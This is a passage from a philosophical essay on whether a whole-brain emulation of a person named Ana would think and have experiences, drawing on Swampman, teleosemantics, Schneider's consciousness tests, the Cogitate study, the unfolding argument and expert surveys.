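Millikan argues that Swampman's actual dealings with the world can't settle what all his thoughts are about. He may never come across molybdenum again, and he may see his supposed wife's sister in the garden, take her for his wife, and never discover the mistake. We would have to consider what he would do in other circumstances. But that doesn't settle the question either, because in some circumstances he would smile at a convincing lookalike from Australia, or take a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one.

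We could exclude these cases by considering only normal circumstances, but Millikan asks what makes circumstances normal. If we mean normal for humans, we are relying on the history of the species, and we still wouldn't exclude visits to Disneyland, which are normal enough for a human. If we mean normal for one person's use of one concept, we have to look at how that person acquired it. Neither meaning applies to Swampman, because he belongs to no species and acquired none of his concepts.

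Millikan admits that asking her opponents for a better rule is not the best way to argue. She shows that the obvious rules fail, but not that every possible rule must. Still, her argument is a good reason to doubt that an emulation's present wiring and surroundings could be enough to make its thoughts be about Ana's mother and nobody else.

### What could a scan pass on?

Davidson and Millikan discuss Swampman, not scanned brains, so we partly have to infer what their theories imply about emulation. The biggest difference is that an emulation resembles the original person because it was made from a scan of their brain, whereas Swampman's resemblance is accidental.

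Millikan's case against Swampman depends on that difference. She says a science studies real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that studying some of them reveals things about the rest. Humans are alike largely because their genes are copies of earlier genes and because selection keeps removing harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson, but nothing connects Swampman's features with those of humans in general. Ana's emulation flinches at a buzz because Ana did, and she did partly because humans evolved to learn from pain. Millikan's reason for excluding Swampman therefore doesn't apply to the emulation.

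Another question is whether copying passes on functions. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg say we should find a trait's function by tracing its lineage back through the mechanisms of inheritance to see what selection favoured it for. A scanner that carries Ana's wasp state into a program might count as such a mechanism. The scanner copies everything in her brain, useful or not, so it doesn't select the state for what it does. But this may not disqualify it, because cells also copy useless DNA along with useful genes, and in both cases the selection happened before the copying.

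Neander gave a less favourable definition in 1991, under which a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. No genes build an emulated neuron, so the emulation's parts have no functions if we apply this definition literally. However, Neander was defining functions in physiology, and her definition doesn't cover functions that come from learning either. I think the case for inheritance by scanning is stronger, but a defender of teleosemantics could consistently reject it.

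The builders might instead give the emulation's states their functions, as engineers give a trackpad the function of moving a cursor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, this won't satisfy most defenders of teleosemantics, because they want to explain how anything comes to be about anything, and a designer's intentions are already about something. States that got their content from the builders would have borrowed it, as a printed sentence borrows its meaning from people. Engineers who copied Ana's brain without understanding it would also intend only that the whole emulation work as her brain did, and would have no intentions about most of its individual states.

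Lalor (1998) is more permissive in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*. He thinks states can get content from any causal process that brings them into harmony with the surroundings, including deliberate design by God. If he is right, a builder's work might be enough to give an emulation's states content.

A copy reconstructed from records is harder to assess. Suppose nobody scanned Ana, so engineers start from a general map of the human brain, adjust it to fit her diaries and videos, and guess the rest. The copy's visual system would derive from real human brains through the map. If a diary described the sting, the copy's wasp state would be indirectly connected to that wasp. But if the engineers made up a memory of a swim that Ana never recorded, it would be like Swampman's memories, with no connection to any swim of hers even if it happened to match one perfectly.

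The table shows where each kind of system could get its functions, if functions depend on history.

| System | Inherited by copying | Conferred by builders | Acquired through new learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Yes, through genes | No | Yes |
| Scanned copy | Yes, if a scanner can pass functions on | Borrowed ones at most | Yes, if it has the functions that learning requires |
| Copy reconstructed from records | Only in parts that derive from real brains or from records of the person | Borrowed ones at most, including in the guessed parts | As for the scanned copy |
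| Chance duplicate | No | No | Disputed |

### How soon could new learning help?

Davidson thinks that Swampman could acquire thoughts by living in the world for a while. Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander disagree, because they think learning can't start without functions that evolution has already provided. According to Neander, Swampman could only "replica-learn", and would end up with replica-beliefs. Other defenders of teleosemantics, such as Nicholas Shea, count learning and even short-term survival as kinds of selection. If they are right, Swampman might start to acquire functions soon after he comes into existence.

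If scanning didn't pass on functions, Ana's emulation couldn't think about anything at first on Davidson's view, and might never be able to on Millikan's. An emulation with no input would have nothing to learn from, so it might never have a thought on either view.

Lalor suggests that Swampman's states could come to have content very soon after he appears. He imagines Swampman appearing just as his original is about to shoo away a fly. If there is a fly in front of Swampman too, his eyes follow it and his hand keeps moving; otherwise he stops. Lalor thinks that once the fly is guiding Swampman's movements, the states controlling his hand are about the fly. He also imagines something moving Swampman to a different planet at every instant, so that he never completes an act of perception. That Swampman's states would have no content, because nothing connects him to any particular surroundings.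 Lalor ends up preferring a more conservative version of this idea, but he still thinks that Swampman's states come to have content.

Brief contact with a fly may be enough for a thought about that fly, but it can't give anyone a memory of a lake in another country. If Ana's emulation got all its content from new encounters, it would soon be able to think about the robot's surroundings but might never again think about the lake where she learned to swim. The scan has to preserve Ana's connection to the lake for the emulation to keep thinking about it.

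### Do we need the past to explain behaviour?

The main objection to historical theories is that a person's present states seem to explain their present behaviour. In *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies*, Tappenden (2016) imagines surgeons replacing someone's brain with a perfect duplicate that formed by chance. The patient would behave just as before. If we attribute thoughts to people to explain what they do, we seem to have the same reason to attribute those thoughts to this patient.

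Putnam described a case that suggests the opposite answer. Spilled paint happens to form what looks like a picture of a tree. The sheet drops onto a planet without trees, where an alien looks at it and forms a mental image. It is hard to believe that the image is of a tree, since neither the paint nor the alien has had anything to do with one. But the alien couldn't use the image to find or climb a tree, whereas Tappenden's patient could do both, so the alien's case doesn't settle the patient's.

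Tappenden, unusually, connects this debate with uploading. He proposes that exact duplicates share a single mind, so their thoughts can't differ. He admits that this is counterintuitive but says it makes mind uploading more plausible. The proposal would be of limited help to an emulation, which would stop being a duplicate of the original brain as soon as the two received different input.

*What really lives in the swamp?* develops the objection through a thought experiment. Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which one it has. Both teams scan their subject's brain, test his memory and model how he finds his way around. The paper argues that the two teams would do equally well using the same methods. If so, explanations that appeal to representations don't depend on the subject's history, and scientists shouldn't define representation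 in terms of that history. The argument covers abilities such as navigation and memory, and doesn't claim that history is irrelevant to other questions, such as how brains evolved.

Software would make the comparison even more exact. Suppose a failing disk ended up, by coincidence, holding the same bits as Ana's scan. If engineers ran both files on identical machines with identical input, the two programs would do exactly the same things. A strict historical theory could still imply that the program from the scan was thinking about Ana's mother, while the program from the failing disk wasn't thinking about anything.

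### Can a historical theory ignore Swampman?

Many philosophers find that implication unacceptable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that in an informal survey of colleagues, Swampman was the most important reason they gave for not adopting teleosemantics.

David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory about real creatures. Our water is H₂O even though we can imagine a world in which some other liquid fills the lakes. Similarly, our beliefs could depend on history even if an imaginary creature could have beliefs without one. Neander and Millikan also reject Swampman as a counterexample, because he doesn't belong to any of the kinds that scientists study.

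*What really lives in the swamp?* accepts that Swampman fails as a counterexample but argues that he can still show which features an explanation relies on. In the same way, researchers have used pieces of cardboard to discover what makes a toad attack its prey. The cardboard isn't a real worm, but it is useful because it lacks most of a worm's features and the toad still attacks it.

This seems right about how a brain produces behaviour, but it is less clear that it also explains error. If the two laboratories studied Ana and a chance duplicate of her, each would find a state that both wasps and hoverflies set off. To call the response to the hoverfly a mistake, they would need a standard of success. The paper replies that scientists can define success without mentioning selection, but Millikan would ask where that standard comes from.

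To show what it would mean to have no standard, Lalor imagines a chance duplicate of himself appearing while he is having a heart attack. It clutches its chest just as he does, but on a historical theory nothing is wrong with its heart, because that heart was never supposed to pump blood. A doctor would surely treat both patients. Louise Antony similarly argues that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. A defender of the theory can answer that the doctor has her own purpose, to keep the patient alive. But then it seems we could also judge Swampman's beliefs by whether they help him get what he seems to want.

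Emulation might also weaken Papineau's reply. He concedes that real Swampmen would be evidence against teleosemantics, and that many of them would be hard to dismiss. Copies reconstructed from records could be real and numerous, and many of their states would be unconnected to the events they seemed to record. If such copies planned and argued as well as anyone, people would find it hard to insist that only some of their thoughts had content.

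### Could experience depend on history too?

Nothing so far implies that Swampman has no experience. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* leaves open that he has experiences but no states with content. As with Twin Earth, drawing a conclusion about experience requires a further claim, here that experience consists in having content.

Dretske and Michael Tye have both held that it does. On their view, which Peters calls strong representationalism, how an experience feels is identical to a certain kind of content. Not all content qualifies, since unconscious mental states have content too. Tye requires the content to be available to affect beliefs and desires directly. He says the person doesn't need the concepts to describe it, so someone can experience a precise shade of red without having a concept for that shade.

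If content also depends on history, a chance duplicate such as Swampman has no experience. If he stubbed his toe, he would shout and hop about but feel nothing. Dretske accepted this result. According to Peters, Tye first held that Swampman is conscious but later agreed with Dretske. Pautz's evidence about smell, colour and pain counts against theories of this kind, though he considers only subjects with a history.

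In 1998, Tye suggested a way for Swampman to have experience. A state in a creature with no design could gain content by tracking things where the creature has settled, provided the creature functions well there for long enough. Peters objects with the example of an animal that avoids a harmless slithering creature. The avoidance only wastes energy, so on Tye's suggestion the state behind it has no content. Then the slithering creatures catch a disease that would kill the animal. Avoiding them now helps it survive, so the state gains content and may become an experience, even though nothing has changed in the animal or its behaviour. It is hard to believe that a disease in one creature could produce experience in another that never touches it.

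Peters's main argument doesn't need Swampman. It runs roughly as follows.

1. At some point, an animal acquired by mutation the first inner state that responded to something in its surroundings and caused useful behaviour.
2. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way.
3. If content requires past selection, the state had content in the offspring but not in the first animal.
4. If experience consists in having such content, the offspring could have been conscious when the first animal was not.
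5. In that case, experience made no difference to how these animals behaved or whether they survived.
6. But experience does make a difference. Pain, for example, makes people pull their hands away from hot plates.

So Dretske and Tye have to give up either their theory of experience or their historical theory of content. Papineau can't dismiss this case as fiction, because such an animal must have existed. One objection is that representation evolved gradually, so there was no first animal to have it. Peters answers that the argument works even if the first state with content differed only very slightly from the one before it.

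A defender of Dretske could question step 5 by arguing that the offspring have the state because it helped their parent survive, so its history explains why it is there to control their behaviour. This is a reasonable account of why animals have pain, but it doesn't explain how feeling pain could make a difference when someone touches a hot plate, because the same inner state without the history would move the hand just as quickly. Peters takes a further problem from Graham Macdonald. If the first animal's state represented nothing, representation can't have helped that animal survive, and it is unclear how selection for representation could have begun.

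A historical theory of experience doesn't require living tissue, so in that way it is less restrictive about emulation than the biological view. If copying passes on functions, Ana's emulation could have experiences like hers. The theory also allows consciousness to survive some cases of gradual replacement. A chip that replaces one of Ana's neurons arguably takes on the neuron's function, because it is there to do what the neuron did. Someone who accepts the theory could therefore agree with Chalmers that Ana would still be conscious after the last replacement, while denying that an accidental silicon duplicate of her would be. But the theory also implies that the program from Ana's scan could be in pain while the program from the failing disk felt nothing. Both programs would run through the same steps, so the first program's pain could not be the cause of its report of pain.

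## What evidence could tell these views apart?

The program from Ana's scan and the identical program from the failing disk would report pain in the same words, so their reports could not show whether only one of them felt it. The same problem affects most disputes about emulation, because a faithful emulation of Ana copies the causes of her speech and will therefore talk about having experiences whether or not it has any.

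A respondent to a survey on preserving brains in McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, makes a similar point. The respondent says that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would be enthusiastic too, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

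### Why an emulation's reports decide little

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the emulation has experience, divided by its probability if it has none. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a completely faithful emulation of Ana would have experience, which is odds of 2 to 3. When asked whether she is conscious, Ana says yes 99% of the time. Her emulation will do the same whether or not it has experience, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, and the observer's estimate should stay at 40%. Longer or more moving conversations wouldn't help, because the emulation would still say what Ana would have said in either case.

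People learn from one another's reports, but they already assume that other people are conscious. When a patient says her headache has gone, her doctor learns which experiences she is having, not whether she has any. If an emulation is conscious, its reports could be just as useful for learning what its experience is like.

### What a mismatch in behaviour could reveal

Observers can learn more from an emulation's behaviour if they aren't sure it is faithful. Suppose there is a 30% chance the model omits some factor that affects Ana's brain, such as a slow chemical signal. Engineers give Ana and the emulation a long series of tasks. If the model omits a factor, there is a 60% chance that their behaviour will differ by more than Ana's own behaviour varies from day to day. If the model is complete, the chance is 5%.

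A mismatch is therefore twelve times as likely if something is missing as if nothing is. Observing one raises the odds that something is missing from 3:7 to 36:7, or from a probability of 30% to about 84%. If the behaviour matches instead, the probability falls to about 15%.

The observer also needs a view about how much the missing factor matters to draw a conclusion about experience. Suppose the chance of experience is still 40% if the model is complete, but 20% if it isn't.

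| | Chance that a factor is missing | Chance that the emulation has experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tasks | 30% | 34% |
| After a mismatch | 84% | 23% |
| After a match | 15% | 37% |

Further matches would bring the chance of experience closer to 40% but never above it. Better tests of behaviour can provide evidence that the emulation is faithful, but not that a faithful emulation is conscious.

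A mismatch of this kind led Shiu and colleagues to suspect that their fly model needed neuropeptides. But a mismatch doesn't show that the missing factor matters to experience, since it might affect only how quickly someone moves.

### Schneider's proposed tests

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests for conscious machines. Udell and Schwitzgebel explain in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that such tests are meant to be neutral, so that people with different theories of consciousness could all accept the result.

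She developed one of them, the AI Consciousness Test, with Edwin Turner. Researchers keep a machine away from the internet and from any information about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as surviving the deletion of its program. If it handles such ideas easily, the best explanation is supposed to be that it knows about consciousness from its own experience. An emulation of an adult wouldn't meet the test's conditions, because it would remember a lifetime of talk about souls and dreams. Researchers might instead emulate a newborn's brain and raise the emulation without such talk. But a faithful emulation would answer as the child would have after the same upbringing, so the likelihood ratio would again be one.

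Schneider's Chip Test is more relevant to emulation. Surgeons temporarily suppress a small part of a person's brain and let a silicon chip do its work, while the person checks whether any of her experience has disappeared. They stop if she reports a loss, such as part of her visual field, and otherwise move on to the next part of the brain. Each chip has to replace less of the brain than any competing theory treats as the basis of consciousness, so that experience would disappear bit by bit. If the person never reports a loss, Schneider takes that as good evidence that the chips support consciousness. One failure might be due to bad engineering, but many failures over a long period would suggest that silicon is the wrong material.

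Udell and Schwitzgebel object that Schneider's test has an "audience problem". Someone who wants the test already distrusts the reports of a person whose brain is entirely silicon, so it is unclear why they should trust a person with one neuron left. Schwitzgebel raises a similar objection to Chalmers's fading argument. Schneider can reasonably trust the reports after the first small replacement, but the later subjects are much more like the all-silicon person whose reports she doubts.

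Adopting a particular theory of introspection doesn't help. Some philosophers think that genuine introspection can't be wrong, because the judgement contains the experience. A doubter who agrees should question whether the later subjects are introspecting at all, and one who thinks introspection can be wrong should question whether theirs is accurate. Optimists about silicon would have believed the all-silicon person without a test.

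Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a more modest use for the Chip Test. It could help people who already think that a certain inner organisation matters, including supporters of IIT, check whether the chips preserve it. A one-step upload might behave like the original person but work very differently inside, for instance by relying heavily on circuits without feedback. Gradual replacement could reveal this difference, because each chip has to work with the living tissue around it.

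Failures would be hard to interpret too. If a subject reports losing the left side of her visual field, something must have changed in the parts of her brain that produce speech. Either the chip sent them different signals, or the tissue it replaced had been influencing them in some way that the chip didn't copy. Either way, the chip failed to reproduce what the tissue did. Even after decades of failures, we still wouldn't know whether silicon can't support experience or engineers haven't copied the brain's functions.

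Schneider suggests that people take the test themselves. Some philosophers would say that a subject who still has an experience has evidence that nobody else has. But the subject couldn't share that evidence, because they would give the same report if the experience had disappeared.

### What partial prostheses could show

Brain prostheses could provide a practical version of this test if they took over the work of living cortex. The visual implants now in trials only send signals into it. The test would need a patient whose surgeons were about to remove a small piece of her visual cortex. Researchers would record the signals entering and leaving that piece, then build a device that responded in the same way. They would switch between the tissue and the device in random order, without telling her which was connected, while she matched colours and rated how vivid they looked.

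If the patient's answers stayed the same, the result would count against claims like Cao's that probably nothing except a neuron could do a neuron's job. It wouldn't count against someone who accepts that devices can do the job but thinks experience would fade without the patient noticing, because they would expect the same answers as a functionalist would.

Her answers might change even though the device's signals matched the tissue's. That would suggest the tissue had been affecting the rest of her brain in a way nobody had measured, perhaps through a chemical that spreads between cells or an electric field. Researchers could then add an artificial version of the field and see whether her old answers returned. If they did, an emulation would need to include the field's effects. But functionalists and field theorists would still disagree about whether the field is part of experience or only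 influences the neurons that are.

Koene argues that a successful brain prosthesis would have to preserve the patient's cognitive abilities and her subjective sense of self. Doctors can measure memory or attention directly, but their evidence that her sense of self was preserved would be mostly what she said and did.

Prosthesis experiments could help settle which parts of the brain's chemistry and physics an emulation must include. That would be progress, because much of the dispute about emulation is about how detailed it must be.

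### Setting theories against each other

Another approach is to find the right theory of consciousness in humans and then apply it to an emulation. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate consortium's experiment, the largest attempt so far to test two theories directly against each other. It compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, a version of workspace theory on which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for broadcasting information.

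Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers who backed neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and from different angles. They watched for particular targets, so some of the other images mattered to the task and some didn't. The team recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy.

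| | IIT predicted | Workspace theory predicted | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents an image | Mainly at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | The kind of image in both areas, but its orientation reliably only at the back |
| Activity while the image stays in view | Lasting activity at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, but a burst at the front only when the image appeared |
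| Which areas synchronise | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly | Neither pattern in the planned analysis |

The electrode recordings gave the clearest results. The team could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, compared with about 70% using activity at the front. Adding the front data to the back data didn't improve accuracy. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded bursts both when the image appeared and when it disappeared. Electrodes in visual areas did record that pattern, so the method could detect it.

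IIT met the agreed standard for lasting activity, although only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long an image was visible. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, even when the face was still on the screen. The team considers the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain the most direct challenge to IIT. This evidence is limited because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where IIT predicts the synchronisation. An unplanned analysis found brief links between visual and prefrontal areas that fit workspace theory better.

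Ferrante and colleagues decline to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measurement in consciousness research, concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and that the study showed more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. Researchers plan to test the two theories in non-human primates and mice, following Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

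We can learn little about emulation from these results. Ferrante and colleagues tested each theory's predictions about where and when conscious activity occurs in the brain, because the theories' mathematical and computational cores are hard to test directly. Supporters could revise those predictions and keep the core, but whether an emulation would be conscious depends on the core. An emulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious if consciousness consists of having information broadcast in the right way, but not if it consists of having the physical structure IIT describes. An emulation of the whole brain would copy both the front and the back of the cortex, so its engineers wouldn't need to know which of them mattered.

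Researchers could repeat the experiment on an emulation, but a faithful emulation would show the same activity as the original brain in the corresponding regions. Doctors sometimes test unresponsive patients for consciousness by sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measuring how complex the response is. A faithful emulation would pass a simulated version of that test too.

### The unfolding argument

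In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support what IIT implies about certain machines. Their "unfolding argument" applies to any theory on which consciousness depends on a system's causal structure and not only on what the system does.

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do.
2. For any network with feedback loops, there could be a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
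3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports.
4. According to IIT, the network with loops may be conscious, but the one without them is not.
5. So no report could show that IIT is right about this difference.

Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or outside science.

Premise 2 is true for any fixed length of time. Engineers could unfold any network the same way they could unfold the two-variable machine, by building a new copy of its circuitry for every step. If each step lasted a thousandth of a second, unfolding one minute of brain activity would take 60,000 copies of the brain's circuitry. Nobody could build that, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle.

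Defenders of IIT can reply that scientists need to test a theory on only some of the systems it covers. They can test it on people, whose reports everyone trusts, by comparing those reports with recordings from inside the brain. If the theory does well, they can apply it to machines, as astronomers apply physics tested on Earth to the inside of a star. The Cogitate study shows that at least some predictions made in IIT's name can fail. But a functionalist theory might fit the same human data and disagree with IIT about an emulation, in which case the data wouldn't favour either conclusion.

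Another reply is that the argument proves too much. A huge lookup table could give the same answers as a person without broadcasting anything, so the argument also threatens workspace theory and most kinds of functionalism. Only a theory that equates consciousness with outward behaviour would escape it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* shows how a functionalist theory can run into this problem. Kanai and Ma previously defined a system's states entirely by how it would respond to every possible series of future inputs. They proved that, on this definition, two systems with the same complete behaviour have the same functional structure, even if one has feedback loops and the other is a lookup table. They now think this definition misses inner differences that probably matter to consciousness.

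Their interference tests are meant to capture those differences. For example, an engineer might disrupt the part that seems to act as a workspace and see which other parts lose access to its information. This would reveal whether the machine has a workspace or a loop, but not whether experience depends on a workspace or a loop. The unfolding argument therefore doesn't show that theories like IIT are unscientific, but it does show that an emulation's behaviour could never confirm IIT's claim that the emulation is unconscious.

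### What each view predicts

For each view, the table lists a prediction that conflicts with at least one rival view. The externalist row concerns what thoughts are about, not what experience is like.

| View | What it predicts that a rival denies | What observation would bear on it | Does any exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | A faithful emulation has the original's experience, whatever it is made of | Whether reports stay the same when a device takes over the work of brain tissue | No, because nobody has matched the tissue's function |
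| Biological | The emulation has no experience unless it is in some sense alive | Whether human experience varies with a property of living cells while signalling stays the same | No clear case, because drugs that affect cells usually change signalling too |
| IIT | The same emulation could have experience on brain-like hardware but not on an ordinary computer | Whether human experience varies with integrated structure | Some, with mixed results in the Cogitate study, but none from computers |
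| Sensorimotor | Experience changes or stops without the right links to movement, even if brain activity stays the same | Whether reports change when only those links change | No, because rewired senses and isolated cortex involve changed brain activity |
| Environmental externalist | After years in a simulated world, the emulation's word "water" refers to simulated water | How the emulation uses and corrects the word | Only human language use and judgements about imaginary cases |
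| Historical | A scanned copy thinks about Ana's mother, but an identical chance duplicate doesn't | None, if the two systems are exactly alike | No |

The best support for the sensorimotor view would be a change in a person's reports while all of her brain activity stayed the same. The experiment in that row could never give this result, because brain activity produces speech. At most, researchers could show that the links to movement help explain why brain activity differs between one experience and another.

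Externalists would have difficulty interpreting what they observe. Suppose the emulation learns it has been living in a simulation and says, "So I haven't drunk water for ten years." This suggests that it still uses "water" to mean H₂O. But an opponent could say that the emulation has only just decided to use the word that way, and its earlier behaviour would fit either interpretation.

In several cases, two views agree about everything anyone could observe:

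- A functionalist and a biological theorist can both accept that an emulation reproduces every signal in a person's brain and everything she would say.
- A functionalist and a defender of IIT can agree about how an emulation behaves on every machine, and about how each machine's circuits affect one another.
- A historical theorist and her opponent can agree about every step that the programs from the scan and the failing disk go through, and about where each file came from.

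More data about these systems wouldn't settle the disagreements. The two sides would have to argue about which view explains more, which makes fewer arbitrary exceptions, and which has consequences that are easier to believe.

Some versions of these views make different predictions that researchers could test. Many biological theorists expect non-living parts to behave differently from neurons, and Mandelbaum expects an emulation without feelings to lack motivation. If an emulation of Ana worked as hard as she did, Mandelbaum could still say it felt nothing, but he would lose one of his reasons for thinking it would be useless.

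### What experts believe

Surveys show which views people find persuasive, but not which are true. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The respondents included 18 people who studied digital minds, 18 who worked on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey asked how likely it was that some computer systems of various kinds could, in principle, have subjective experiences.

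| Kind of system | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations, such as whole-brain emulations | 88% | 81.3% |
| Other systems, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 76.4% |
| Machine-learning systems, such as language models | 70% | 64.7% |

This question is weaker than whether a faithful emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious, because someone could give a high estimate if they think *some* brain simulation, perhaps on unusual hardware, could have experience. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though this was still the most popular view.

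Many participants supported their answers with familiar arguments, such as gradual replacement and the lack of evidence that consciousness requires biology, so their confidence is not independent evidence that those arguments succeed. Participants were also much less confident that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation, giving this a median probability of 15%.

Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work on biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, to take a survey, and 22 replied. They asked respondents what they thought of whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that it was done optimally and on brain-like hardware if necessary. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that it would be revival and "allow for continuity of experience", and 13 of them mostly or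 fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned against, four of whom mostly or fully expected that it would not, and one respondent was unsure.

The question combines whether the emulation would have experiences with whether it would be the same person. Someone who expected a conscious copy but not their own survival would have to answer no. Because the question allows brain-like hardware, a supporter of IIT could answer yes without thinking that an emulation on an ordinary computer would feel anything. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who work in the field are likely to be optimistic about it, partly because some have careers or money at stake.
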